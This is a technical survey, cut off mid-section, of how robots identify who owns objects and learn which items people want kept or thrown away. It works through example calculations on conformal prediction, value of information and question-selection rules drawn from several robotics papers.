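Tan's robot learned about ownership when people corrected it. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced ActOwL, a system that asks who owns an object. It starts with a list of the objects in a home or laboratory, including their positions and appearance, and a list of possible owners. A language model separates shared objects, such as refrigerators and printers, from those that individuals own, such as backpacks and cups, and ActOwL asks only about the individually owned objects.

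ActOwL guesses who owns each object using a statistical model that assumes one person's things tend to lie near each other and look alike. It then asks about the object with the highest information gain, meaning the one where an answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. If the owner of one red cup is likely to own the other red objects around it, a question about the cup can settle who owns several of them. A language model words the question and interprets replies such as "mine" or "my father's". ActOwL then updates its guesses and chooses the next object to ask about.

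Hashimoto and colleagues measured how well ActOwL grouped objects by owner. In a simulated home with 12 objects and three people, it did better than systems that chose objects at random or left out the language model. The simulation favoured ActOwL because the researchers had given each person's things a consistent colour and put them close together. In their real laboratory, with 48 objects and seven people, everyone's laptops and bottles looked much the same. ActOwL was only slightly more accurate there than random questioning, and typically needed about 40 questions before its guesses settled.

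In a second simulation, with 20 objects, the language model classified boxes as shared when they belonged to individuals. ActOwL therefore never asked about them and could not correct the mistake, so it did worse than the same system without the language model. Sorting objects by common sense saves questions about shared objects such as refrigerators, but when the language model wrongly classifies an object as shared, the system has no chance to find out who owns it.

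### Scores and lists of possible owners

The system in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* had data on where objects were but not on who had been using them. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) added this information in a system called COIN. COIN gives a language model each person's role and occupation and a summary of who has used the object, how often and how recently. The model also receives information about nearby and similar objects, including their owners where COIN has an answer or a confident estimate. The model then returns a score between 0 and 1 for each possible owner.

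These scores aren't probabilities. If the model gives Mary a score of 0.8 for each of 100 objects, nothing ensures that about 80 of them are hers. COIN handles this with *conformal prediction*, a method that turns scores of any quality into a list of candidates with a known error rate. It leaves the scores unchanged and uses a calibration set, a group of objects whose owners are known, to find how low a true owner's score can go.

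Suppose the calibration set has nine objects. For each one, take 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true owner, so that a large number means the model did badly. In increasing order, the nine numbers might be

0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, **0.40**, 0.70.

COIN allows an error rate of 20%. With nine calibration objects, the method calculates (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and takes the eighth number in the list, 0.40. The candidate list for any new object then contains everyone whose score is at least 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

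This works because a tenth object from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has an 80% chance of ranking among the first eight, in which case its true owner scores at least 0.60 and is on the list. This holds however the language model arrives at its scores, as long as the new object resembles the calibration objects. The 80% guarantee is an average across objects, so the list might include the owner for nearly every laptop but only half the cups.

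An error rate of 20% is far too high for deciding what to destroy. A designer who wanted the owner on the list 99% of the time would need at least 99 calibration objects, because with fewer, only a list of everybody is sure to meet that target.

### One owner or all of them?

Shared objects cause a problem in this calculation because COIN uses only the highest score among the owners. Suppose the third calibration object, with 0.05, is a kettle that Ana and Ben own together, and the model gave Ana 0.95 and Ben 0.30. COIN counts this as an excellent result, although the model almost failed to identify Ben as an owner.

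The guarantee therefore applies only to finding at least one owner. Hashimoto and colleagues state an 80% chance that the list contains *all* the true owners, but this doesn't follow from using the highest score. To get that guarantee, they would have to use the lowest score among the true owners. The kettle's number would then rise from 0.05 to 0.70, the eighth number in the list would also be 0.70, and the cutoff would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. The table shows the effect on four new objects.

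| Object | Ana | Ben | Chloe | List that should include one owner (0.60) | List that should include all owners (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Ana | Ana |
| Mug | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.10 | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Notebook | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Umbrella | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Nobody | Nobody |

If the robot only needs to find someone to ask about the notebook, the shorter list is enough. If it will throw the notebook away once everyone on the list agrees, Ben could lose his half of the notebook because the robot used the shorter list.

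The umbrella's empty list means only that the model has no good candidate, so someone may still own it. COIN can't usefully handle this case, because it measures uncertainty as 1 minus the average score of the people on the list, and an empty list has no average. Its experiments contained no ownerless objects, so they didn't test whether it could distinguish an abandoned umbrella from one whose owner it couldn't identify, which a cleaner often has to do.

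### Twenty-eight questions about 34 objects

Hashimoto and colleagues tested COIN in a simulated house with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects, using seven days of activity. They measured subset accuracy, which counts an object as correct only if the system names all its owners and nobody else. COIN scored 0.988 and asked an average of 28.4 questions.

| Method | Subset accuracy | Questions |
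|---|---|---|
| COIN | 0.988 | 28.4 |
| ActOwL | 0.674 | 19.7 |
| Choose the most frequent user | 0.647 | 0 |
| Choose the last user | 0.588 | 0 |
| COIN without questions | 0.574 | 0 |

COIN asked about 84% of the objects. At that rate, the office with 400 stray items would need 334 questions. Telling the robot who owned each of the 34 objects would have taken fewer than six more answers.

Almost all of COIN's advantage came from these answers. Without them, it scored slightly lower than a rule that gives each object to whoever used it most. A robot could pick 28.4 objects at random to ask about, apply that rule to the rest, and expect to score about 0.94 if people answered correctly. COIN's more elaborate reasoning added less than five percentage points to this. The family's roles and the usage history saved some questions, since COIN needed 33.3 questions without the roles and 32.5 without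 the history to reach about the same accuracy.

COIN asks so many questions because it stops only when every remaining object looks at least as certain as the most certain 5% of the calibration objects. This requirement is separate from the 20% error rate of the candidate lists and much stricter. It also made COIN ask who owned the sofa and the bed, which common sense could have settled. ActOwL's sorting step is meant to avoid such questions, though in the laboratory it classed beds as individually owned.

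A cleaning robot could stop much earlier, because it usually needs only one person to ask. According to the published scores, the most frequent user of each of the 34 objects was one of its true owners. The rule of naming that user as the owner lost marks only because it never named a second owner. In this simulated house, a robot could have found an owner to ask about any object by counting how often each person used it, without asking any questions first.

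Owners are harder to identify in real offices. The researchers generated the usage history themselves and made borrowing occasional, so owners used their own things more than anyone else did. COIN also received accurate roles and a complete history, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that a system in a real home may have neither.

### Watching instead of asking

*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a system that tries to work out who owns an object without asking anyone. It runs on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. As the robot moves around, it recognises people and objects it has seen before and records who did what with which object, where and when. When someone asks whose bottle this is, a language model searches these records and answers with a name, "shared" or "unknown". The model is instructed to give more weight to repeated, specific actions, such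 as drinking from the bottle, than to holding it or standing nearby.

A second agent chooses where the robot watches. It gives priority to rooms where people often handle things and rooms it hasn't visited recently. In 15 simulated offices, it detected changes more reliably than eight other strategies. It moved between rooms 30 times on average, compared with 182 times for the strategies that moved at every step.

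Huber and colleagues report 100% accuracy on ownership questions in a simulated office, but the test contained only five of them. A system that was right 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Huber and colleagues' system also worked from error-free records, but a version that couldn't look up people's interactions with objects scored 33%, which suggests that those records matter.

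A better test used three hours of a television sitcom. COOL had to recognise the characters and their belongings itself, and it answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Accuracy fell only to 81% when the researchers deleted 40% of its observations, but it fell to 50% when they consistently mixed up half of the identities. A robot that consistently mistakes Ana for Ben will conclude that her belongings are his, and watching for longer won't correct the error.

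In a real office with ten people and 20 objects, the robot had to find things such as a particular person's backpack. It succeeded in 37 of 40 runs that depended on ownership, which shows that it can use evidence about owners. The researchers had made sure that its memory contained the observations each task required, so these runs don't show that the robot will usually have such evidence.

A cleaning robot often won't have seen anyone use the object it might throw away. People use their laptops and bottles every day, but an umbrella left in the stand since spring and a cable behind the desk have no recent history of use. The robot often most needs to ask about objects like these, which nobody touches. A robot that had watched since spring might remember who brought the umbrella in, but everyone in the office would have to accept months of recording. COOL stores data that can re-identify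 people, and Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone it observed. They recommend limiting what data such a robot keeps and who can see it, and suggest that the robot ask when the evidence is unclear.

### Things people borrow, share and give away

COIN's tests separate three patterns of use. The reported scores correspond to 10 objects that only their owners used, 15 that other people sometimes borrowed, and 9 that several owners used about equally. The table gives the subset accuracy for each pattern.

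| Method | Used only by the owner | Sometimes borrowed | Used equally by several owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last user | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.111 |
| Choose the most frequent user | 1.000 | 0.733 | 0.111 |
| COIN, with questions | 0.980 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The simple rules identify owners perfectly until people start to share objects. *Whose Is This?* labels the last-user rule with the names of Tan and colleagues, but their system also used position, colour and what people told it, so the paper's table doesn't measure how well that system would have done.

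Borrowing and joint ownership can look identical. If Ana and Ben both use a mug, they may own it together, or Ben may be borrowing it from Ana. COOL's instructions are to answer "shared" when the evidence points to several people. Tan's system records joint ownership if two people both claim an object, and has no norms for borrowing. Either system could treat Ben as an owner of Ana's mug. This does little harm when the robot is only asking questions, since Ben can tell it that the mug is Ana's, but it is dangerous when the robot is deciding whether to throw the mug away, because it might accept Ben's permission.

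Gifts cause the opposite error. Blake and Harris (2009) describe experiments in which three- and four-year-olds were unsure whether a toy given as a present belonged to the giver or the recipient. The children were more likely to choose the recipient if the toy was in a wrapped box. A robot relying on its camera has the same difficulty, because giving and lending can involve the same movement, and usually only the words or the occasion distinguish them.

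A robot that infers ownership from total use will also be slow to recognize a gift. Suppose Ana uses a mug twice a day for 50 days, then gives it to Ben, who uses it just as often. A robot that counts all uses will go on naming Ana for another 50 days. If it counts only the latest use, it will name Ben at once, but it will also name anyone who borrows the mug. COIN gives its language model both the totals and the dates for up to a year, so the model could in principle detect a lasting change. Seven days of test data are too few to tell whether it does, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave long-term changes of ownership to future work. COOL works out the owner again each time someone asks, which should help, but in its office trials the backpack only moved and kept the same owner.

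A robot can reduce these errors by recording when and how it learned each owner's name. If Ana said in March that a mug was hers, that record is still good evidence in April. But if Ben has used the mug every day since the summer, the robot has reason to ask again in December.

### The cup that went to the wrong person

In the simulated house, COIN made an error that more evidence of the same kind would not have fixed. At first its scores didn't clearly show whether a cup belonged to Mary, the mother, or Tom, the son. As it asked about other objects, the scores became more definite, and it assigned the cup to Mary, although it was Tom's. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that links between objects can reinforce a wrong hypothesis until the whole set of guesses is consistent.

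For example, suppose the robot thinks a cup is probably Mary's, and the cup is next to a plate whose owner it doesn't know. The cup makes it more likely that the plate is Mary's too. The robot then reconsiders the cup, finds that it is next to what is probably Mary's plate, and becomes surer that the cup is hers. It has learned nothing new, but has counted one weak piece of evidence twice. Because COIN asks first about the objects it is least sure of, the added confidence also makes the robot ask about the cup later.

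Tan and colleagues anticipated this kind of loop. When someone forbids an action, their system starts from its guesses based on position and colour, but it never uses the resulting conclusions as examples for later guesses. COIN's instructions let its language model treat both confirmed owners and confident estimates as known facts about neighbouring objects. If COIN passed on only confirmed owners, a guess about the plate could not have supported its estimate of who owned the cup. COIN would lose some useful hints and might have to ask more questions, but it already asked 28.4 questions for 34 objects, so it could not add many.

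## Learning from a few examples what a person would throw away

Suppose Ana has told the robot to clear her desk of anything she doesn't want, and the robot has learned that a half-used notebook there is hers. It still has to work out whether she wants the notebook. Common sense helps if Ana is like most people. The state of her desk helps if she has had a chance to remove what she didn't want. Her earlier choices help if the reasons behind them also apply to the notebook.

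### Common sense about other people's things

A language model has learned from a lot of text about what people keep and throw away, so it can tell that a candy wrapper is probably rubbish without knowing anything about Ana. Researchers have mostly tested this common sense on tidying, where a robot has to put each object where its owner wants it. For *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) wrote 96 short scenarios, each with a list of objects, two to five places to put them and one person's preferences. A language model that didn't see the preferences put 45.6% of the objects in the right place, compared with the roughly 30% expected from random guessing.

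The model made sensible choices, but they didn't match the person's. For example, it put a white shirt in the closet when the person kept light-coloured clothes in a drawer.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests with several reasonable answers, only one of which matched an invented user's preferences. Without information about the user, which a more capable model would also have lacked, the models averaged 50.3% on kitchen requests, 28.0% on tidying a house and 30.8% on fetching objects.

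### What people have left in place

The state of a room is some evidence of what the people in it want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it mustn't break the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still in one piece. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot goes around it.

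Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences, written θ, which give a value to each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each θ, it works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state, *s*, by adding up all the ways she could have got there:

P(*s* | θ) = sum over possible pasts of P(past, *s* | θ).

The method then chooses the preferences θ that best explain the room, allowing for a prior over preferences, and adds them to the robot's instructions. A feature that would look the same whatever Alice wanted gives the robot no information about her preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an untrodden carpet as an example of an informative feature. Because walking on the carpet would have left footprints, the robot can infer that people have deliberately walked around it.

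The inference works only for things Alice could have affected. In another test, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so the algorithm inferred that she was indifferent to vases, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, its inference also covered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The same difference matters on Ana's desk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she wants a certain object, and that every week she throws out half of the unwanted things in plain view. If the object is still there after four weeks, the chance that she wants it rises to

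0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5⁴) = 64%.

Suppose a cable is behind the desk, where she has only a 2% chance each week of noticing and removing an unwanted item. After the cable has been there for four weeks, the probability that she wants it has risen only from 10% to about 11%. With the office costs used earlier, the robot should keep the object on the desk and ask about the cable.

The robot also needs to know how long Ana has had to tidy. Shah and colleagues found that assuming a longer period strengthened the evidence about what to avoid. If Ana moved in last week and the robot thinks she has been there for a year, it will mistake clutter she hasn't had time to tidy for things she has chosen to keep.

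The algorithm can also misinterpret why something has disappeared. In one simulation, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she didn't want batteries, because either preference could explain the missing battery. Similarly, a cleaner that sees the biscuits in Ana's drawer disappearing shouldn't conclude that she wants to get rid of biscuits, since she may be eating them.

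Shah and colleagues could add up all the possible pasts because their rooms were small grids with known rules. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that sum with learned models that work backwards from the present, and used them to reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single observed state.

Preferences inferred from the state of a room usually favour leaving it alone, but a cleaner is told to change it. Shah and colleagues combined the inferred preferences with the instructions using an adjustable weight, but suggested that the robot could instead tell the person when the two conflict and ask what to do. A cleaner would face this conflict with nearly every item it is unsure about throwing away.

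### TidyBot turns examples into a rule

TidyBot, a wheeled robot with one arm, learns from a few of the user's choices. The user might write that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The model then applies the rule to objects the user never mentioned, such as navy socks.

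In the 96 scenarios, the model saw two examples for each place and had to put away two new objects for each.

| Method | New objects put in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense, without examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, without writing a rule | 78.5% |
| Copying the most similar example | 83.7% |
| Examples, with a rule written by the model | 91.2% |
| Rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Having the model write a rule first added nearly 13 percentage points. When the model's rules failed, it was most often because the model had listed the examples instead of generalising from them. The human-written rules did so well partly because the scenarios had neat rules to find.

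Wu and colleagues also ran the robot in eight real room layouts, each with ten objects and three runs. It put away 85.0% of the 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot located, given the category the robot had assigned. The errors occurred because the overhead camera missed 7.5% of the objects, the image classifier put 4.5% of the rest in the wrong category, and the arm sometimes failed to carry out the move. Misidentifying an object is worse than missing it, because the robot may throw it away instead of leaving it on the floor.

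TidyBot treats a bin like any other place to put things. One of its examples sends soda cans to a recycling bin, and its accuracy score would count a shirt in that bin as no worse a mistake than a can in a drawer. With the office costs, throwing away a wanted shirt would be 50 times as bad as keeping an unwanted can.

### A torn envelope, a flyer and a receipt

Suppose Ana bins a torn envelope with a printed address, a flyer for last month's concert and an old receipt. A robot that summarises her choices might write the rule "throw away paper". But "throw away old paper" and "throw away paper without handwriting" fit just as well, and the three rules would give different results for other things on her desk.

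| Item | "Paper" | "Old paper" | "Paper without handwriting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old handwritten letter | Bin | Bin | Keep |
| Today's printed agenda | Bin | Keep | Bin |
| Note written this morning | Bin | Keep | Keep |

The letter matters most because Ana probably couldn't replace it. The robot should therefore ask, "Would you throw away an old handwritten letter?" If she says no, only the third rule fits, and the robot can also decide about the agenda and the note. If she says yes, the first two rules remain. Both give the same result for all old paper, so the robot needs another question only if it has to clear recent paper too.

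The robot can also estimate how likely Ana's choices would be under each rule. Suppose a computer program produces 36, 21, 75 and 84. All four are multiples of 3, which would happen only about once in 80 times if the program chose at random from the numbers up to 100. A learner that follows the *size principle* therefore prefers the narrowest rule that fits. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) uses number puzzles like this one to compare language models with such a learner.

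Suppose Ana had 80 pieces of paper, of which 40 were old and 40 had no handwriting. If she chose three at random from everything she wanted to throw away, her choices would be eight times as likely under either narrow rule as under "paper". Starting from equal probabilities, the robot would assign about 6% to "paper" and 47% to each narrow rule. That would leave a 47% chance that Ana wanted the letter, so the robot should still ask.

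People rarely choose examples at random, though. Ana may have binned whatever was on top of the pile, and that pile may have contained no handwriting. Her desk gives the robot some separate evidence. If the letter has been in plain view for ten years, she has had many chances to throw it away and hasn't, so it is less likely that she throws out all old paper.

All three rules could also be wrong in the same way. Suppose Ana has kept an old printed concert programme as a souvenir. It is paper, it is old and it has no handwriting, so it would go in the bin under every rule. A robot that asks only when its rules give different results would throw it away without asking.

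### Systems that ask when several rules fit

In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a robot that compares rules in a similar way before putting groceries in a refrigerator. It watches two demonstrations, and a language model proposes five preferences that fit both. The robot makes a plan for each preference and checks whether any one plan would work well enough under all five. If so, it goes ahead without asking. Otherwise it asks the yes-or-no question with the highest information gain, updates the probability of each preference and checks again.

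In 100 simulated tests, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the user's in 58% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. Summarising the demonstrations without asking, as TidyBot does, succeeded in 35%. Letting a language model run the whole conversation succeeded in 39% and took more than three times as many questions as APRICOT.

APRICOT's rule for when to stop asking would suit a cleaning robot, because it avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change the plan. But Wang and colleagues assume that one of the five candidate preferences is equivalent to the user's real one, and a robot that makes this assumption can't protect the concert programme.

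Hyk and Saisubramanian start from example requests instead of demonstrations. Their system, CLIPR, looks for how the possible answers differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about any differences the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes a short list of rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with TidyBot's method, which received examples with the correct answers but couldn't ask questions.

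| Task | CLIPR | TidyBot's method | Common sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83.3% | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Tidying a house | 47.8% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Fetching preferred objects | 67.1% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Another language model played the user in these tests. In the kitchen, asking questions added little to good examples. A model that saw the same kind of examples with their answers, but wrote no rules, scored 82.8%. CLIPR was wrong more than half the time when tidying a house, the task closest to clearing an office.

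CLIPR did better with 30 real participants, each of whom answered up to five questions about kitchen preferences. It then chose correctly in 84.0% of scenarios like those it had prepared for, compared with 69.5% for a system that asked similar questions but kept the transcript instead of turning it into rules. On less familiar scenarios, CLIPR scored 87.3% and the other system scored 85.3%. Nearly all participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences.

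CLIPR keeps checking its rules after the first conversation. If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it may ask another question, and it accepts a new rule only if the rule doesn't make it perform worse on decisions the user has already judged. These checks require the user to accept or correct every decision, which Ana can't do for a letter she doesn't know was thrown away.

A robot may also have to find out whether Ana ignored something because she doesn't care about it or because she wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time but varies its distance from the laptop, so the robot can't tell whether the distance matters. The researchers' system looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, names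 them and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind. The robot learned the person's preferences better from these requests than from random ones.

Ana's three pieces of paper pose the opposite problem. None has handwriting on it, so a robot looking for variation might infer that she deliberately avoided handwritten paper, when there was none within reach. Her examples don't show whether she would throw away handwritten paper, so the robot would have to ask.

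A good time to ask may be while the person is still holding the item. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used smart glasses to let a household robot see what a person was handling and ask about it during the task. Of the 18 people who tried this while tidying, 11 preferred it to teaching the robot unprompted or answering questions afterwards. Participants didn't have to recall the situation as much as when the questions came later, though some felt interrupted.

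### People who don't follow neat rules

Real people are less consistent than the rules behind TidyBot's test scenarios. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects on pictures of shelves, refrigerators and other furniture. Each person arranged six sets of objects. In a comparison using one refrigerator, people's arrangements varied more from one set to the next than arrangements made from written rules. For example, one person put a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times.

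A version of TidyBot's method put 44% of objects where these people had put them. A new system that allowed for several acceptable places scored 59%, but it had more information, including several earlier arrangements rather than one. Some of the remaining errors may not have mattered, since the 108 other people who judged the results tolerated most reasonable differences in placement. A cleaner has less room for such differences, because throwing away a letter someone wanted to keep is not a minor error in placement.

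People's rules may also depend on the situation. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) quotes someone who wanted a robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends. Another person didn't mind a robot folding laundry, but not while they were at the closet. Ana might likewise keep every draft until a project ends, then throw them away. The robot couldn't learn that condition from three discarded drafts unless it also recorded when she threw them away.

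A robot can't predict some choices just by watching. In *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) tried to predict which objects people in simulated households would use next. In many cases, such as a choice between cereal and oatmeal, nothing in the data indicated what the person would do. Letting the system ask a limited number of questions raised its F1 score, which combines missed and false predictions, from 0.57 to 0.60. Similarly, a robot can't learn from watching Ana's desk today that she plans to finish her notebook next month.

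Most tidying systems also assume that every object belongs somewhere in the room. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) added the option of leaving an object unplaced, which is closer to a cleaner's decision. In its test data, the share of objects left unplaced ranged from 3% for a user who liked clutter to 72% for one who displayed only a few things. A language model generated these users, so the range doesn't show how much real people differ.

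The system learns a small model of each user and consults a language model only when the small model is uncertain about an object. This reduces the number of calls to the language model, but the language model can only add common sense and its own reading of the same evidence. If the robot is unsure whether Ana is sentimental about concert programmes, it should ask her.

### How many questions a good rule can save

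None of these placement scores measures how often a robot would throw away the right things. But we can use TidyBot's score, 91.2%, to estimate how useful a fairly good disposal rule would be. Suppose a rule correctly classifies 91.2% of wanted items and the same share of unwanted ones, and the robot applies it to the 100 cables and pens and 50 notebooks from the office example.

If the robot follows the rule without asking anything, it throws away 1.7 wanted items on average and keeps about 11 unwanted ones, for a total loss of about 195 units. Asking about all 150 items gives a loss of 150 units. Following the rule without asking is therefore worse than asking about everything, even though the rule is right more than nine times in ten.

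The rule is more useful as evidence. Before applying the rule, the robot gives each cable or pen a 5.5% chance of being wanted. If the rule marks one as rubbish, the chance falls to about 0.6%, low enough for the robot to throw it away. If the rule marks it as wanted, the chance rises to 38%, so the robot should ask. Each notebook starts with a 28% chance of being wanted. If the rule marks one as rubbish, the chance is still 3.6%, so the robot asks. The robot can keep any notebook the rule marks as wanted.

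| What the robot does with the 150 items | Questions | Wanted items lost on average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule | 0 | 1.7 | 195 |
| Asks about every item | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Combines the rule with its earlier probabilities | 47 | 0.5 | 102 |

How many questions the robot can skip depends on how accurate the rule is. If the rule were right only 59% of the time, the robot would have to ask about all 150 items. The calculation also assumes that the rule's mistakes are spread evenly across different kinds of items. A rule such as "throw away old paper" could be right about hundreds of receipts and wrong about every letter, so the robot needs a separate estimate for letters before it uses the rule to throw one away.

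## Choosing which question to ask next

Even with a fairly good rule about what people throw away, the robot had 47 questions left about cables, pens and notebooks. If people lose patience after ten, the robot should choose those ten carefully. A *selection rule* scores every question the system could ask, and the system asks the one with the highest score. The score can measure how much an answer would teach the system or how much it would improve the system's decisions, and the highest-scoring question often differs between the two.

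### The item the robot is least sure about

In *uncertainty sampling*, the system asks about the item whose answer it finds hardest to predict. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and falls to zero as the system becomes certain, so the robot asks about the item whose *p* is closest to 50%. This makes sense if every mistake is equally bad, but otherwise the robot can ask about the wrong item.

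| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone wants it | 50% | 5% |
| Loss from a false discard | 2 | 100 |
| Loss from a false keep | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Expected loss if the robot discards it | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss if the robot keeps it | 1 | 1.9 |
| Most that an answer can save | 1 | 1.9 |

The robot should ask about B first, because the value of information is higher. Its best guess about B, which is to keep it, loses 1.9 units on average, while guessing about A loses only 1. Uncertainty sampling would have the robot ask about A first. If asking a question itself loses 1 unit, asking about A is no better on average than guessing.

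The value of information also applies to questions with many possible answers and systems with many possible actions. For a question *q*, it is

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) × max E[*U* | *y*] − max E[*U*],

where *y* is a possible answer and *U* is how good the result is. Each "max" stands for the best action given what the system knows at that point.

Suppose people will answer only 50 questions about the 400 items in the office. The notebooks are the most uncertain group, at 0.86 bits each, compared with 0.31 for the cables and pens. Asking about the notebooks reduces the robot's total loss from 311 units to 289, but asking about half of the cables and pens instead reduces it to about 267.

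These figures cover only the item asked about. If Ana owns 30 of the cables and treats them all alike, one answer from her saves 30 times as much, or about 57 units, so the robot should start with her.

Uncertainty sampling also assumes that more answers would make the system less uncertain. Suppose Ana keeps about half of her old pens, with no pattern to her choices. The robot's estimate of the chance that she will keep the next pen will always be close to 50%, so it will keep asking about pens without learning a rule for them.

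Calculating the value of information requires more numbers, and one wrong number can make a good question look worthless. In the keepsake example, the robot wrongly estimated almost no chance that anyone wanted the keepsake, so asking about it seemed worthless.

### Where models disagree

A system can also train several models on the same answers and ask about the item on which their predictions differ most. Machine-learning researchers call this *query by committee*. One way to score disagreement is to let each model vote and calculate

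−Σ *v*(*y*) log₂ *v*(*y*),

where *v*(*y*) is the share of models that predict the answer *y*.

The three rules that fitted Ana's envelope, flyer and receipt can serve as a committee. They split two to one on each of the old letter, today's agenda and this morning's note, so all three questions get the same score. But in the earlier calculation, "paper" had a probability of only 6%, and the two narrower rules had 47% each. Both narrower rules keep the note, so the robot is already 94% sure the note should be kept. Asking about it would give the robot 0.32 bits of information, compared with almost 1 bit for the letter or the agenda.

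Votes can also exaggerate small differences. If five models give a pen a 49% chance of being wanted and five give it 51%, the vote is tied, which counts as the highest possible disagreement even though all ten predictions are almost the same.

The method relies on the models disagreeing wherever they might be wrong. But models that have learned from the same few examples often make the same mistakes, as Ana's three rules did with her souvenir concert programme.

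### When the two options are the same

Many robots learn from comparisons. The robot shows a person two or more ways of doing a task, such as two paths for reaching a plate, and the person picks the best one. The robot usually models the person as scoring each option by a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. It has to learn the weights, written ω, from the person's choices.

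People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the options are close. The standard model of noisy choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward, *R*. For two options,

P(choose A) = exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

If the rewards are equal, the person chooses A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) applies the same model to people's demonstrations and multiplies the rewards by a *rationality coefficient*, β. Someone with a β of zero acts at random, and someone with a large β almost always does what they prefer.

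For several years, a popular way to choose comparisons was *volume removal*. When the person answers, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about ω by the chance that someone with those preferences would have given that answer. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot picks the question with the largest expected shortfall, which is

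1 − Σ P(*y*)²,

where P(*y*) is the probability it gives to each answer. With two options the maximum is 0.5, and a question reaches it whenever the robot thinks both answers are equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that a comparison between two identical options always reaches this maximum. Whatever people want, they will choose each option half the time, so every hypothesis loses half of its probability. When the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before the question.

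Information gain avoids this by taking account of how unsure the person would be:

information gain = *H*(answer) − average over ω of *H*(answer | ω).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences. For identical options both terms are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

Suppose the robot thinks Ana is equally likely to want a bare desk or her piles of paper left alone, and that 95% of the time she picks the option she prefers. Either way, she would prefer a dry desk to a wet one.

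| Options shown to Ana | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Ana's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical desks | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A bare desk or one with her piles | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| A dry desk or a wet one | 0.10 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

Volume removal had worked reasonably well in earlier research even though the question that scores highest under it is useless. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this question is hard to find, so the search usually settles on another one, which can still be very hard for people to answer. For example, if a robot has learned only that someone wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1.

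Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulations, including a driving task and a robot that tossed a capsule into baskets. With 100 randomly generated sets of preferences, information gain led to faster learning in all four. They then tested the rules with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tests. In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

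These results depend on a realistic model of how people choose. If the robot thinks Ana can easily tell two arrangements apart when she can't, it will overestimate how much it can learn from her answer.

### Preferences that lead to the same behaviour

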